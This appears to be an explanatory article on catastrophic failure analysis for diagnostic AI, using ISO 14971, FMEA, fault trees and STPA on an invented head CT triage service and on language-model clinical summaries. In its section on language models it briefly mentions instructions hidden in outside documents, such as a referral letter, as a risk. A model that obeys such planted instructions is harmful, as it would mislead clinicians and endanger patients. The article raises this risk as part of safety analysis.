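# Catastrophic failure analysis for diagnostic AI: listing worst cases, estimating their risk, and the limits of safeguards

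## What counts as a catastrophic failure of diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that helps to find disease or rule it out. Some of it reads scans, some moves urgent cases up a doctor's list, some estimates how likely a patient is to fall ill, and some answers questions about symptoms in ordinary language. Like every test, it makes mistakes, but most do little damage because a clinician corrects them or the disease becomes apparent while there is still time to treat it. Catastrophic failure analysis deals with wrong outputs that nobody notices until a patient has died or suffered permanent injury. Analysts try to list such failures before they happen, estimate how bad and how frequent each would be, decide which are tolerable, and find out whether the safeguards work.

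*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, traces structured methods for studying failure to the years after the Second World War, when engineers developed them in response to the growth of aviation and worries about nuclear power stations. Makers of medical devices now work to an international standard, ISO 14971, whose third edition dates from 2019; van Vroonhoven convened the working group responsible for it. Medical AI took up the subject late. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a recent shift from reporting the best performance a system can reach to looking for the worst mistake it could make.

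### What a miss does in each kind of tool

A miss, or false negative, happens when the reader, human or machine, does not report disease that is present. The harm it can do depends mostly on who looks at the case afterwards.

Triage tools reorder a radiologist's reading list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a device class for them in February 2018 and wrote it into the regulations two years later (Federal Register, 2020). Under that rule, reproduced by FindLaw, the software alerts clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. It doesn't point to a place in the image or take any scan off the list. If the software misses a finding, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist will still read it. But flagged scans jump ahead, so the patient may wait longer than without the software, and the radiologist may read the unflagged scan with less suspicion.

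Detection aids, which the FDA covers in its order *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (Federal Register, 2020), direct a clinician's attention to portions of a scan. When the software misses an abnormality, it leaves it unmarked. The clinician still has the whole image, but someone who has learned to expect marks can assume that an unmarked scan is clear. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Related software characterises a lesion that somebody has already found, and its worst miss is rating a cancer as harmless. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *From X-Rays to AI*, most of the computer-aided detection devices that the FDA has authorised support a clinician's decision and are not the primary diagnostic tool.

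Some tools clear cases with no human reading. Oxipit announced in 2022 that its ChestLink software had clearance in the European Union to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Such a tool would typically sign off the scans it finds normal and pass the rest to people. A miss is then close to final, because nobody looks at the image again unless the patient comes back with symptoms. For the scans the software signs off, its miss rate becomes the miss rate of the whole service.

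Risk scores turn measurements such as blood results and vital signs into a number, and staff act when the number passes a threshold. A miss occurs when a sick patient's score stays below the threshold. A low score usually triggers no action, and there is no image for a second reader to check, so nothing prompts anyone to question it. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms.

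Language models and other generative systems produce text. Aidoc's First Read, which has an FDA designation for promising new devices, drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve (AuntMinnie, *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*). Other systems answer typed questions from doctors, or from patients at home with no doctor involved. In both cases, a miss is an omission from fluent prose, such as a draft report that never mentions a bleed or advice that discusses migraine but not haemorrhage. These misses are hard to count because the output has no fixed set of answers and rewording a question can change the reply. Regulation is also uneven. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute thinks recent FDA guidance could affect software that summarises a radiologist's own findings, while software that analyses images directly remains a regulated device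 (AuntMinnie, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the tool reports disease in a patient who doesn't have it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease in whom the tool detects it, so a tool with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of them. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom the tool reports no disease. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the disease.

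RAPS gives the test results for BriefCase, a triage tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The test set held 619 X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. Sensitivity was 94.2%, so the tool flagged 131 of the X-rays with pneumothorax and missed 8. Specificity was 90.8%, so it also raised 44 false alarms.

Prevalence in that test set was 22%, which is far higher than many hospitals would see. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read 1,000 X-rays of which only 50 showed the condition, it would flag about 47 of the 50, miss 3, and raise about 87 false alarms. About one alert in three would be correct, compared with three in four in the test. Staff who use such a tool every day see many false alarms and hardly any misses. They also discover each false alarm as soon as they open the scan, whereas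 a miss produces no alert to prompt them to open it. Daily experience with the tool is therefore a poor guide to its worst failures.

### An invented head CT service

Suppose a hospital network uses a triage tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist reads every scan, starting with the ones the tool flags. The example and its numbers are invented, but products of this type exist. The FDA (2020) cleared one, CuraRad-ICH, as triage software.

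| Quantity (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Head CT scans a year | 100,000 |
| Scans that show a bleed | 5,000 (prevalence 5%) |
| Bleeds the AI misses | 250 (5%, so sensitivity is 95%) |
| Share of bleeds a radiologist misses when working unaided | 4% |
| Share of bleeds missed by both that end in death or permanent disability | 1 in 10 |

If the radiologist misses 4% of the 250 bleeds the AI misses each year, the same share as for other bleeds, then 10 patients a year have a bleed that neither reports, and one of the 10 dies or is permanently disabled.

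The estimate of ten patients assumes that the AI and the radiologist miss bleeds independently. Liu and colleagues give some reason to accept this. They attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, with causes such as an incomplete search of the image. Software searches the whole image, so they expect people and machines to err on different cases. But they also list subtle findings as a cause, and a very faint bleed may be hard for both to detect. The unaided radiologist misses 200 of the 5,000 bleeds. If all 200 were among the 250 that the AI misses, the number of patients whose bleeds both miss would rise from ten to 200, and catastrophic outcomes would rise from one a year to twenty.

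However, an unaided radiologist would also have missed those ten bleeds, so the tool has failed to help these patients but has not made their care worse. It makes care worse when the missing flag causes the radiologist to read the scan later, or less carefully, than they would have without the tool.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

One of the ten invented patients is a man of seventy who has fallen and hit his head. His scan shows a thin bleed at the edge of the brain. The software doesn't flag it, so the scan waits behind flagged ones. A tired radiologist reads it as normal. The emergency doctor sends the man home and tells him to keep taking his blood thinner. The bleed grows, and he dies two days later.

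ISO 14971, whose definitions van Vroonhoven sets out, distinguishes between harm, hazards and hazardous situations. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation arises when people are exposed to a hazard. In most devices the hazard is physical, such as a live wire or a dose of radiation, but in diagnostic software it is wrong information. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, from the consultancy Johner Institute, notes that this confuses manufacturers, because information can't injure anybody unless a person acts on it. In the man's case, the hazardous situation is that he has a bleed and his report lists none, and the harm is his death. The software's miss came earlier in the sequence of events, and the radiologist had a chance to stop the sequence at that point.

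Two probabilities describe it. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. They come from an annex to ISO 14971, as Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains in a column that warns against a common slip, the assumption that a hazardous situation always ends in harm. The probability of harm is the product:

P = P1 × P2

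In the invented network, 10 scans in 100,000 end with a bleed that both readers have missed, so P1 is 1 in 10,000 scans. P2 is 1 in 10. P, the product of the two, is therefore 1 in 100,000 scans, which is the one patient a year at 100,000 scans a year. Van Vroonhoven calls the split helpful but not mandatory. It is very helpful for diagnostic software because different people have the evidence for each half. P1 depends on the software and whoever reads the scan after it, while P2 depends on the disease, how soon the patient returns, and what a doctor can still do by then.

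Severity is how bad the harm is. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines it, in the standard's wording, as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard. Risk combines severity with the probability of harm. A safeguard, which the standard calls a "risk control", is any measure that lowers the severity or the probability. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the invented network, the radiologist's reading is a safeguard, so the 1 in 100,000 figure is already a residual risk.

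Some writers on AI define risk differently. In the final draft of a new specification on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) notes that its general AI documents define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. That definition suits a company worried about its business plan, but a hospital that used it could put a late software delivery and a patient's death in the same category.

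Van Vroonhoven also gives a reason not to study only catastrophes. One hazardous situation can lead to harms of different severity, each of which needs its own estimate, and a milder harm that happens more often can add up to the larger risk. Late diagnosis may be such a harm in the invented network. The radiologist catches 240 of the 250 bleeds that the software misses, but catches some of them late, after reading the flagged scans. An analyst who counted only the ten bleeds that both missed would leave out those 240 patients.

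### One patient or many

Device risk assessments often use "catastrophic" for the highest level of severity, which a single death is enough to reach. The risk table in the English NHS's *Core Information Standard* instead reserves the word for death or permanent life-changing incapacity in multiple patients, and rates the same harm to a single patient as "major".

The definition matters because software repeats its errors. Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may occur once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong whenever certain conditions are present. A failure mode repeatedly produces the same kind of error, often with similar consequences. A blind spot in software endangers patients at every hospital running the same version on the same day, whereas a radiologist's blind spot endangers only that radiologist's patients.

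Two failures in the invented network could do the same harm to each patient but differ in how far that harm can spread and how much of it a hospital could prevent by finding the cause early. In the first, one patient dies each year after an unlucky double miss, and the cases have little in common. In the second, a software update leaves the tool unable to detect bleeds on images from one model of scanner, and the number of patients lost rises every day until somebody notices. The NHS table works well for the scanner fault and less well for the yearly death. An analyst who scores missed bleeds case by case will write "major", while a colleague who adds up the same failure over several years could defend "catastrophic", and the table gives no rule for choosing between them.

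It is safer to use separate names: catastrophic harm for the death or permanent disability of one patient, and repeated failure for one error that strikes many. (Liu and colleagues also use "catastrophic failure" for a collapse in a system's output after a barely visible change in the input, which may or may not hurt anyone.)

### Who does the analysis, and by which standards

The manufacturer does most of the risk management, since only the manufacturer can change the software. ISO 14971 sets out six steps for manufacturers: plan the work, assess each risk, control it, evaluate the total remaining risk, review everything before sale, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. The American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), has the same text as the international one. The standard covers software, and others besides manufacturers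 may use it. It requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. It also doesn't cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. A manufacturer could therefore follow every clause without settling whether the invented network should rely on the tool at three in the morning with one radiologist on duty.

The US rule for triage software requires the maker to provide a hazard analysis and to test the device on enough cases from important subgroups, meaning sets of patients or scans that share a feature, such as an associated disease or a type of scanner. The label must describe situations in which the device may fail.

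In England, at least, hospitals share responsibility for assessing risk. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains for NHS England that two national standards apply to health IT: DCB0129 binds suppliers, and DCB0160 requires hospitals to assess the risks of using a system in their own setting. A manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 file private and disclose only the residual risks, but it must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case. Neither DCB standard covers stand-alone diagnostic software that isn't part of a health IT system, so a hospital may have a full safety case for one AI tool and very little information about another.

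It is a little unclear how binding these standards are. Shahidipour calls them mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the current duty as one to "have regard to" them, with stronger powers available for future versions. The review also acknowledges that the current texts, from 2018, do not deal adequately with AI. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a 2025 survey of NHS organisations, conducted through freedom of information requests, which found that 70% of the 14,848 digital technologies in use had no documented safety assurance and 17% had full assurance. Those figures cover all digital health technology, not just AI, but hospitals that skip the paperwork for ordinary software probably do not do much better with AI.

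Guidance written for machine learning is very new. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), a specification on how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It adds no requirements to the parent standard, and it does not apply to devices that employ large language models or generative AI. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the certification body NSF finds this boundary unclear, since language models are machine-learning models by the document's own definition. NSF says manufacturers will have to decide for themselves whether the exclusion covers a case such as a language model restricted to answering "bleed" or "no bleed", and justify the decision in their files. A language model that counts as a medical device still falls under ISO 14971, but its maker has less guidance on how to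 apply the standard.

NSF also complains that the specification lists risks but rarely explains how serious they are or how to measure them. The final draft is more concrete about who should assess them, recommending a team with knowledge of machine learning, IT and security, algorithm testing, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. That is a lot of people for a small company, but each may lack knowledge that the others have. The engineer who trained the head CT model may not know how long an unflagged scan waits at night, and the radiologist may not know which scanners supplied the training data.

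## Listing the ways the system can fail

Each member of the team that ISO recommends knows a different part of the service, and the team's first job is to list what could go wrong. Engineers call this prospective hazard analysis. The US Department of Defense was using it by the early 1960s to assess the reliability of its systems, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* compares two such methods, only one of them designed specifically for healthcare, and describes a routine that these methods broadly share. An experienced team from several professions gathers manuals and process maps, then works through the process looking for risks.

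### Intended use, misuse and the pathway

The team begins by writing down what the tool is for. For the invented head CT tool, they might write that it flags adult head CT scans that may show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. This excludes using the tool on children or to decide that a patient has no bleed.

Next, the team lists the ways people will probably depart from the intended use. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) includes foreseeable misuse among the things that engineers of medical devices must identify. Such misuse need not be malicious, and it belongs on the list whoever is to blame. For example, an emergency doctor at night might see no flag and send a patient home before the radiologist has read the scan, or a child's scan might reach the tool because the routing rule checks only the body part.

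Gangopadhyay and colleagues also point out that the same technical failure can be more or less dangerous depending on the intended use and the patient. A missing flag causes little delay if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, but a patient can die if doctors treat the missing flag as an all-clear.

The team then maps the pathway. In the invented network, a doctor orders the scan, a radiographer takes it, and the scanner sends the images to the tool. The tool analyses them and, if it finds a bleed, sends an alert that moves the scan up the reading list. A radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, and the doctor acts on it.

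The length of the list depends partly on how finely the team divides this map. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 hazard analyses in radiotherapy. Several of these applied the same method to stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams at a small target, and they listed anywhere from 99 to 409 failures. Differences between the clinics' procedures probably don't explain all of this fourfold range.

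### Forward from each step

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each step on the map and asks what could fail, why, with what effect, and who would notice. Eight rows for the invented network might look like this:

| Step | What could fail | Why | Effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Doctor leaves the patient's fall and blood thinner off the request | Rushed form | Radiologist doesn't know to search for a thin bleed | The doctor, if the report doesn't fit the patient |
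| Image transfer | Scanner sends the wrong series: images processed to show bone | Someone renamed a scan protocol | Tool analyses images on which blood hardly shows; no flag | Nobody, since the radiologist opens the correct series |
| Analysis | Tool misses a type of bleed that was rare in its training data | Too few examples to learn from | No flag; scan waits | Radiologist, on reading the scan |
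| Analysis | Tool misses a tiny bleed | Faint signal | No flag; scan waits | Radiologist, though tiny bleeds are hard for people too |
| Alert | Tool finds the bleed, but the alert never reaches the reading list | Network fault | No flag; scan waits | Radiologist finds the bleed but not the lost alert |
| Reading | Missing flag reassures the radiologist, who reads quickly and misses the bleed | Automation bias | Report lists no bleed; patient goes home | Nobody, until the patient gets worse |
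| Reading | Radiologist dismisses a correct flag | Many earlier false alarms | Report lists no bleed; patient goes home | A second reader, if there is one |
| Report | Radiologist reports the bleed, but the treating doctor doesn't see the report | Change of shift | Treatment starts late | The next doctor to open the record |

Teams usually also score each row and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps rank the failures but doesn't identify new ones.

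Four of these failures leave the radiologist with an unflagged scan: the wrong series, the rare bleed, the tiny bleed and the lost alert. A healthy patient's scan has no flag either. A radiologist who finds an unflagged bleed will probably assume that the algorithm missed it, so a broken network connection could go unrepaired for weeks.

Published tests of real tools help fill in the rows. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* describes a head CT model that missed epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer lining, when tested on outside data. The model gave similar probabilities to scans with and without such a bleed, so moving its threshold would hardly have helped. Scarce training examples are a plausible cause. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* reports 16 misses by a bleed detector at a British company that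 reads scans remotely. Nine were subarachnoid bleeds, on the brain's surface, and the auditing radiologist described eight of those as small or tiny. The auditors judged none of the 16 significant. But an epidural bleed can kill within hours, so a single row for "tool misses a bleed" would mix failures that need different responses.

A hospital can't simply copy another site's list. In the British audit, patient movement caused the most false alarms, 21 of 69. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, the most common cause was calcium deposits, with 16 of 46. In that study, the software also detected a bleed on a scan that was reported as normal in the final report, so a correct output from the tool doesn't guarantee a correct report.

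*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies a simplified FMEA to an example workflow, in which AI software looks for tumours on a cancer patient's PET/CT scan before a physician decides on treatment. The paper takes the method from radiotherapy, where clinics run machines with so many parts that something may fail at any time. The first pass leaves out the checks that a clinic already has, so that confidence in them doesn't bias the list.

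The AI is a single box on their map. They listed a hardware fault, a model that isn't robust, and unsuitable input as possible causes of a faulty prediction. "Faulty AI output" then appears again as a cause of misinterpretation in the physician's step, because an FMEA traces a failure's effects through later steps. They assumed that the clinic knew nothing about the model's robustness, so they treated a wrong prediction from a model that isn't robust as very hard to detect, and this cause was the largest risk in the table. Their remedies include training for clinicians, a second signature on decisions, and enough time to interpret the images.

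The example shows that AI fits into an ordinary FMEA. But "a model that isn't robust" is a very broad row. From it, a clinic knows to check more carefully but not which patients to check. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their robustness tests with hospitals, and a hospital needs that information to split the row into more specific failures, like the two types of missed bleed above.

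Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is the wrong technique for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, so a given cause keeps producing failures until someone changes the design. She adds that FMEA focuses on parts and so misses failures that emerge from the whole system. Her first objection is a strong reason not to assign a neural network a failure rate as if it were a pump. It applies less to the head CT table, whose rows describe conditions such as a renamed protocol or a rare bleed. Her second objection is harder to answer and is a good reason to use other methods alongside FMEA.

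### Backward from the harm

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also notes that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. Many accidents happen only when two things go wrong together. In a fault tree analysis, the team writes the outcome it fears at the top of a page and works backward to the causes. It joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the outcome, and with an AND gate if all of them are required.

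For the invented network, the top event could be a bleed that remains untreated for six hours after the scan. Any one of three branches leads to it (OR):

- The radiologist doesn't open the scan in time. This needs two things (AND): no flag reaches the reading list, and unflagged scans are waiting six hours or more. The flag is absent if the scanner sent the wrong series, the tool missed the bleed, or the alert got lost (OR).
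- The radiologist reads the scan in time but misses the bleed, and nobody questions the report within the six hours (AND).
- The radiologist reports the bleed, but treatment doesn't start.

With a letter for each event, the tree becomes a line of logic:

T = ((W or A or L) and Q) or (M and N) or R

T is the untreated bleed. W is the wrong series, A is the tool's miss, L is the lost alert, and Q is the long queue. M is the radiologist's miss, N is nobody challenging the report, and R is a correct report that doesn't lead to treatment. Multiplying out the brackets gives five combinations, which engineers call cut sets, each sufficient to cause the top event, T: W with Q, A with Q, L with Q, M with N, and R alone.

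R does not require a second failure. A perfect AI tool would not prevent it, and a manufacturer that analysed only its own software would never list it.

Mercolli and colleagues regard AND gates as safety features, because several things must go wrong at once, and they advise starting quality checks at the OR gates. But an AND gate protects patients only while its conditions are usually false. On a quiet afternoon, Q is false and a missing flag does no harm through the first branch. At three in the morning, with one radiologist on duty, Q may be true for hours. During those hours, the wrong series, a missed bleed or a lost alert is enough by itself to cause harm through that branch. The FMEA table doesn't show this, because its rows on the missed bleeds and the lost alert end at "scan waits" and don't include the length of the wait.

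The tree can hide links between its branches. A missing flag can delay the reading and also make the radiologist less suspicious, so W, A and L all make M more likely. The FMEA row on the reassured radiologist records that link, but a team that drew the tree without the table could easily leave it out. A fault tree also covers only the outcome at the top, so the team would have to think of unnecessary treatment after a false alarm and draw another tree for it.

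### When every part works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, covers accidents in which nothing has broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts it with older techniques, which aimed to predict accidents from single-component failures. STPA treats safety as a control problem. People and machines give instructions and receive information back, and an instruction that is wrong for the situation can cause harm even when it is followed correctly.

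The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, lists four losses, among them harm to the patient from treatment and damage to the department's reputation. Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what instructs whom, and what feedback returns. It then goes through each instruction and asks how it could be unsafe. Sulaman and colleagues give four ways, which for the invented tool's instruction "read this scan next" might work out as follows:

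| How the instruction is unsafe | In the invented network |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | The tool sends no alert for a scan with a bleed |
| It is wrong | Alerts for harmless calcium deposits push a patient with a real bleed down the list |
| It comes too early or too late | The alert arrives after the doctor has sent the patient home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The list clears a flag as soon as anyone opens the scan, and a nurse opens it to check a name |

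The first row repeats what the FMEA found. The last row is a new failure, in which the list clears flags as designed, the nurse does her job correctly, and a scan showing a bleed still goes back into the ordinary queue. Two correct instructions can also conflict. If the list sorts scans first by the tool's flag and then by the doctor's urgency mark, a patient whom the doctor can see deteriorating will wait behind every false alarm. Missing feedback can also hide a failure. If the radiologist's screen doesn't show which images the tool analysed, the radiologist has no way to discover that the tool received the wrong series.

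The final step is to find out why an unsafe instruction might occur and change the design. The team must then repeat the analysis, because the change may be unsafe too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning systems, gives the example of a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers. A similar problem could arise with the head CT network if a hospital suppressed flags on blurred scans because patient movement caused the most false alarms in the British audit. A brain bleed can make a patient confused and restless, so the filter would also remove true alerts for some of the sickest patients.

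*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to a clinical AI that warns of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. It lists twelve unsafe instructions across three relationships: the software warns the physician, the physician orders a blood culture, and the physician diagnoses and treats the baby. Only the first concerns the software's output, where alarms can be missing, false, late or too numerous. The other two concern physicians' actions, so measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal these failures. For example, a physician might fail to order a test because they rely too much on the algorithm.

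However, STPA usually doesn't look inside the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed its use on systems with machine learning and found that the smallest unit in every study was a whole component. In the head CT example, an analysis at that level would list "the tool sends no alert for a scan with a bleed" without mentioning epidural bleeds or scanner protocols. The survey proposes an extension called DeepSTPA, but a hospital without access to the model's internals would still have to rely on test results and on what radiologists know about difficult bleeds.

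### How different are the results?

Supporters of STPA claim that it finds hazards that older methods miss, but published comparisons only partly support this. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with FMEA and found results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. But Sulaman had also led the earlier STPA, so some of its findings could have carried over into the FMEA. A car's braking system also has far fewer people giving instructions than a hospital does.

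Balgos (2012), in an MIT master's thesis called *A systems theoretic application to design for the safety of medical diagnostic devices*, reached the opposite conclusion. He studied an accident involving a diagnostic analyser using CAST, a method based on the same theory as STPA but designed for analysing past accidents. He found hazards that were not in the original analysis, an FMEA with added ranking by severity. This is fairly weak evidence for STPA as a way of listing failures in advance, since Balgos knew about the accident and the original team did not.

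Hindmarsh and colleagues include a radiotherapy study that offers a more even comparison because it applied both methods to the same treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe instructions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These totals aren't comparable because a scenario is a smaller unit than a failure mode. The FMEA also identified eight failure modes as high-risk, whereas the STPA did not rank its findings. This may partly explain why 75% of the 62 radiotherapy analyses used FMEA and only 10% used STPA.

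In the head CT example, the methods differ mainly in what they lead the team to examine. The team found the lost alert and the rare bleed through the FMEA because it had to consider every step. The fault tree showed how dangerous the night queue is, and STPA led the team to the flag that a nurse clears. A hospital with little time could do an FMEA of the whole pathway, draw fault trees for the two or three outcomes it fears most, and use STPA where software and staff direct each other's work.

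Some teams may want a language model to write the first draft of the list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, 29 of them about FMEA. The models quickly produced useful candidates, but they repeated entries and wrote generic ones. They also missed rare hazards, which is a serious defect in an analysis of catastrophic failure.

### Why language models make the list hard to close

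The invented CT tool has two outputs, a flag or no flag. A language model that summarises a patient's record can write almost anything, and researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to such text. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models for Clinical Text Summarization* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies. Half of them analysed failures, mostly inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations (statements with no support in the source), but their definitions of these failures varied widely. Only one study analysed the risk to patients.

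Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. They adapted FMECA, which adds a severity ranking to FMEA, and call the result the first framework of its kind for clinical summaries written by language models. Eight experts from different disciplines read the literature, brainstormed, and listed 14 failure modes by category. They also wrote five-point scales for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how easily someone would detect it.

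The Geneva group then tested the framework on 36 discharge summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had written from the real records of four patients. Reviewers marked the failures independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, and by the end it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on severity and detectability. They rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 and felt confident using it.

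These results suggest that clinicians can apply the list fairly consistently. They provide much less evidence that the list covers what could hurt patients, because four patients from one hospital, summarised by one model, can't produce many rare failures. The reviewers' agreement on failure modes was also far from perfect, even with a shared list and a round of practice.

A failure mode in generated text also has no typical effect. In the head CT table, a lost alert always means an unflagged scan, but a summary could omit a brain bleed or an old sinus infection. The list can therefore include every category without showing the worst case in each, so reviewers have to judge each error's severity individually.

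The system may also make errors that a team of radiologists would not expect. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) sorted 100 hallucinations in summaries written for patients. Forty-five were recommendations for follow-up that the report didn't support, only two were invented diseases, and none were errors in anatomy. Some failures clustered around single words, which few teams would think to list. In cases involving the word "suspicious", GPT-5-mini failed 24 times out of 46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 27 times.

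Omissions cause a further difficulty because people disagree about what counts as one. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a system that searches generated summaries of hospital stays for missing information. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of its suggestions. They agreed that 71 were meaningful omissions and disagreed about another 70. If experts disagree that often about whether a failure has occurred, the number of failures found depends heavily on who reviews the summaries.

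Omissions are also harder to notice. A doctor may recognise a false statement on reading it, but a missing statement leaves nothing on the page to recognise. Automated checkers seem to have the same trouble. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of clinical notes, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.811 on wrong statements and 0.575 on omissions, though the exact gap is uncertain because only the first figure rests on independent labels from physicians. Telling the judge to check for completeness too mostly made it more likely to flag any text, whether or not it contained an error. On texts that contained wrong statements but no omissions, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%.

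Even the published error rates are hard to use for building a list, because a team can't use them to predict which sentences will be wrong. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45% across 12,999 sentences. *CARE* (2026) cites another study in which 42% of summaries contained at least one hallucination. These results are closer than they look, because the first hallucination rate counts sentences and the second counts whole summaries. If 1.47% of sentences were hallucinations and they occurred independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

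*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) lists several other risks: an overconfident tone, advice that generalises from the wrong kind of patient, sensitivity to the wording of a request, variable output, and hidden instructions in outside documents that the model reads. Because output varies, a team can't test a case once and treat it as settled. A stranger can also add a failure that did not exist when the team met, by hiding instructions in a referral letter.

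Khlaaf proposes restricting the system before analysing it. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where engineers specify the conditions under which a vehicle should work. She argues that without such limits, a general model has so many uses that assessing its risks becomes intractable. The invented network might limit its model to turning a radiologist's dictated findings on an adult head CT into a draft report. A team could analyse that task in a few meetings. But if the screen has a free text box, some doctor will eventually use it to ask whether to restart a patient's blood thinner. The hospital can either remove the box or add that question, and whatever else people might type, to its list of foreseeable misuse.

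## Checking the list and testing for failures nobody foresaw

A team can't tell from its own list which failures are missing, so it can compare the list with one that a second team makes for the same process, or with accidents that have already happened. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) made both comparisons for two hospital antibiotics and found large gaps.

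### Two teams, one process

In 2009, Shebl recruited 14 staff from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust and split them into two teams of seven, mostly by when they could meet. Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. The teams each held four 90-minute meetings to do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if staff get the dose wrong. Both teams had the same start and end points and ground rules. Shebl describes this as the first time two groups had done the same FMEA in parallel.

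The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They shared none of their top five priorities, and the risk priority numbers for the 17 shared failures added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other. The teams' membership probably explains some of these differences. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists put pharmacy review on its map twice.

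Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the lists against three years of the trust's incident reports. Twenty-two reports were within the scope of the analysis, and 13 of them described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven described omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two described prescriptions for the wrong route.

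Both teams had come close to listing omitted doses. One gave its joint highest score to the drug being given at the wrong time. The other mentioned that an unclear change to a prescription could leave a patient with no dose. But it recorded the missing dose as an effect of the unclear prescription, so it never asked what else might cause one. The invented head CT table has the same weakness. It lists "Scan waits" as an effect in three rows, but no row covers why the queue is long.

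Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 staff who had been invited to the meetings but hadn't taken part. Three replied, all consultants, and one named failures the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies. A hospital that relies on busy colleagues to review its list should expect a similar response.

The incident reports are a limited check on a list of catastrophes, because there were only 22 and those that matched a listed failure had caused minor harm or none. They show that the teams missed a common failure, but are little help in estimating how many rare and deadly ones the teams missed. A hospital that has just bought an AI tool has even less local history to check its list against.

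Neither study involved AI, so the figures don't apply to the head CT network. The antibiotic teams analysed work they did or supervised, and most of the failures were things people could imagine themselves doing. Nobody in a hospital has that kind of experience with a new neural network, so a list for an AI tool will probably have more gaps, although Shebl's results can't prove it. But AI is easier to study than nursing in one respect, because a hospital can run thousands of stored scans through a tool overnight and look at every mistake without putting a patient at risk.

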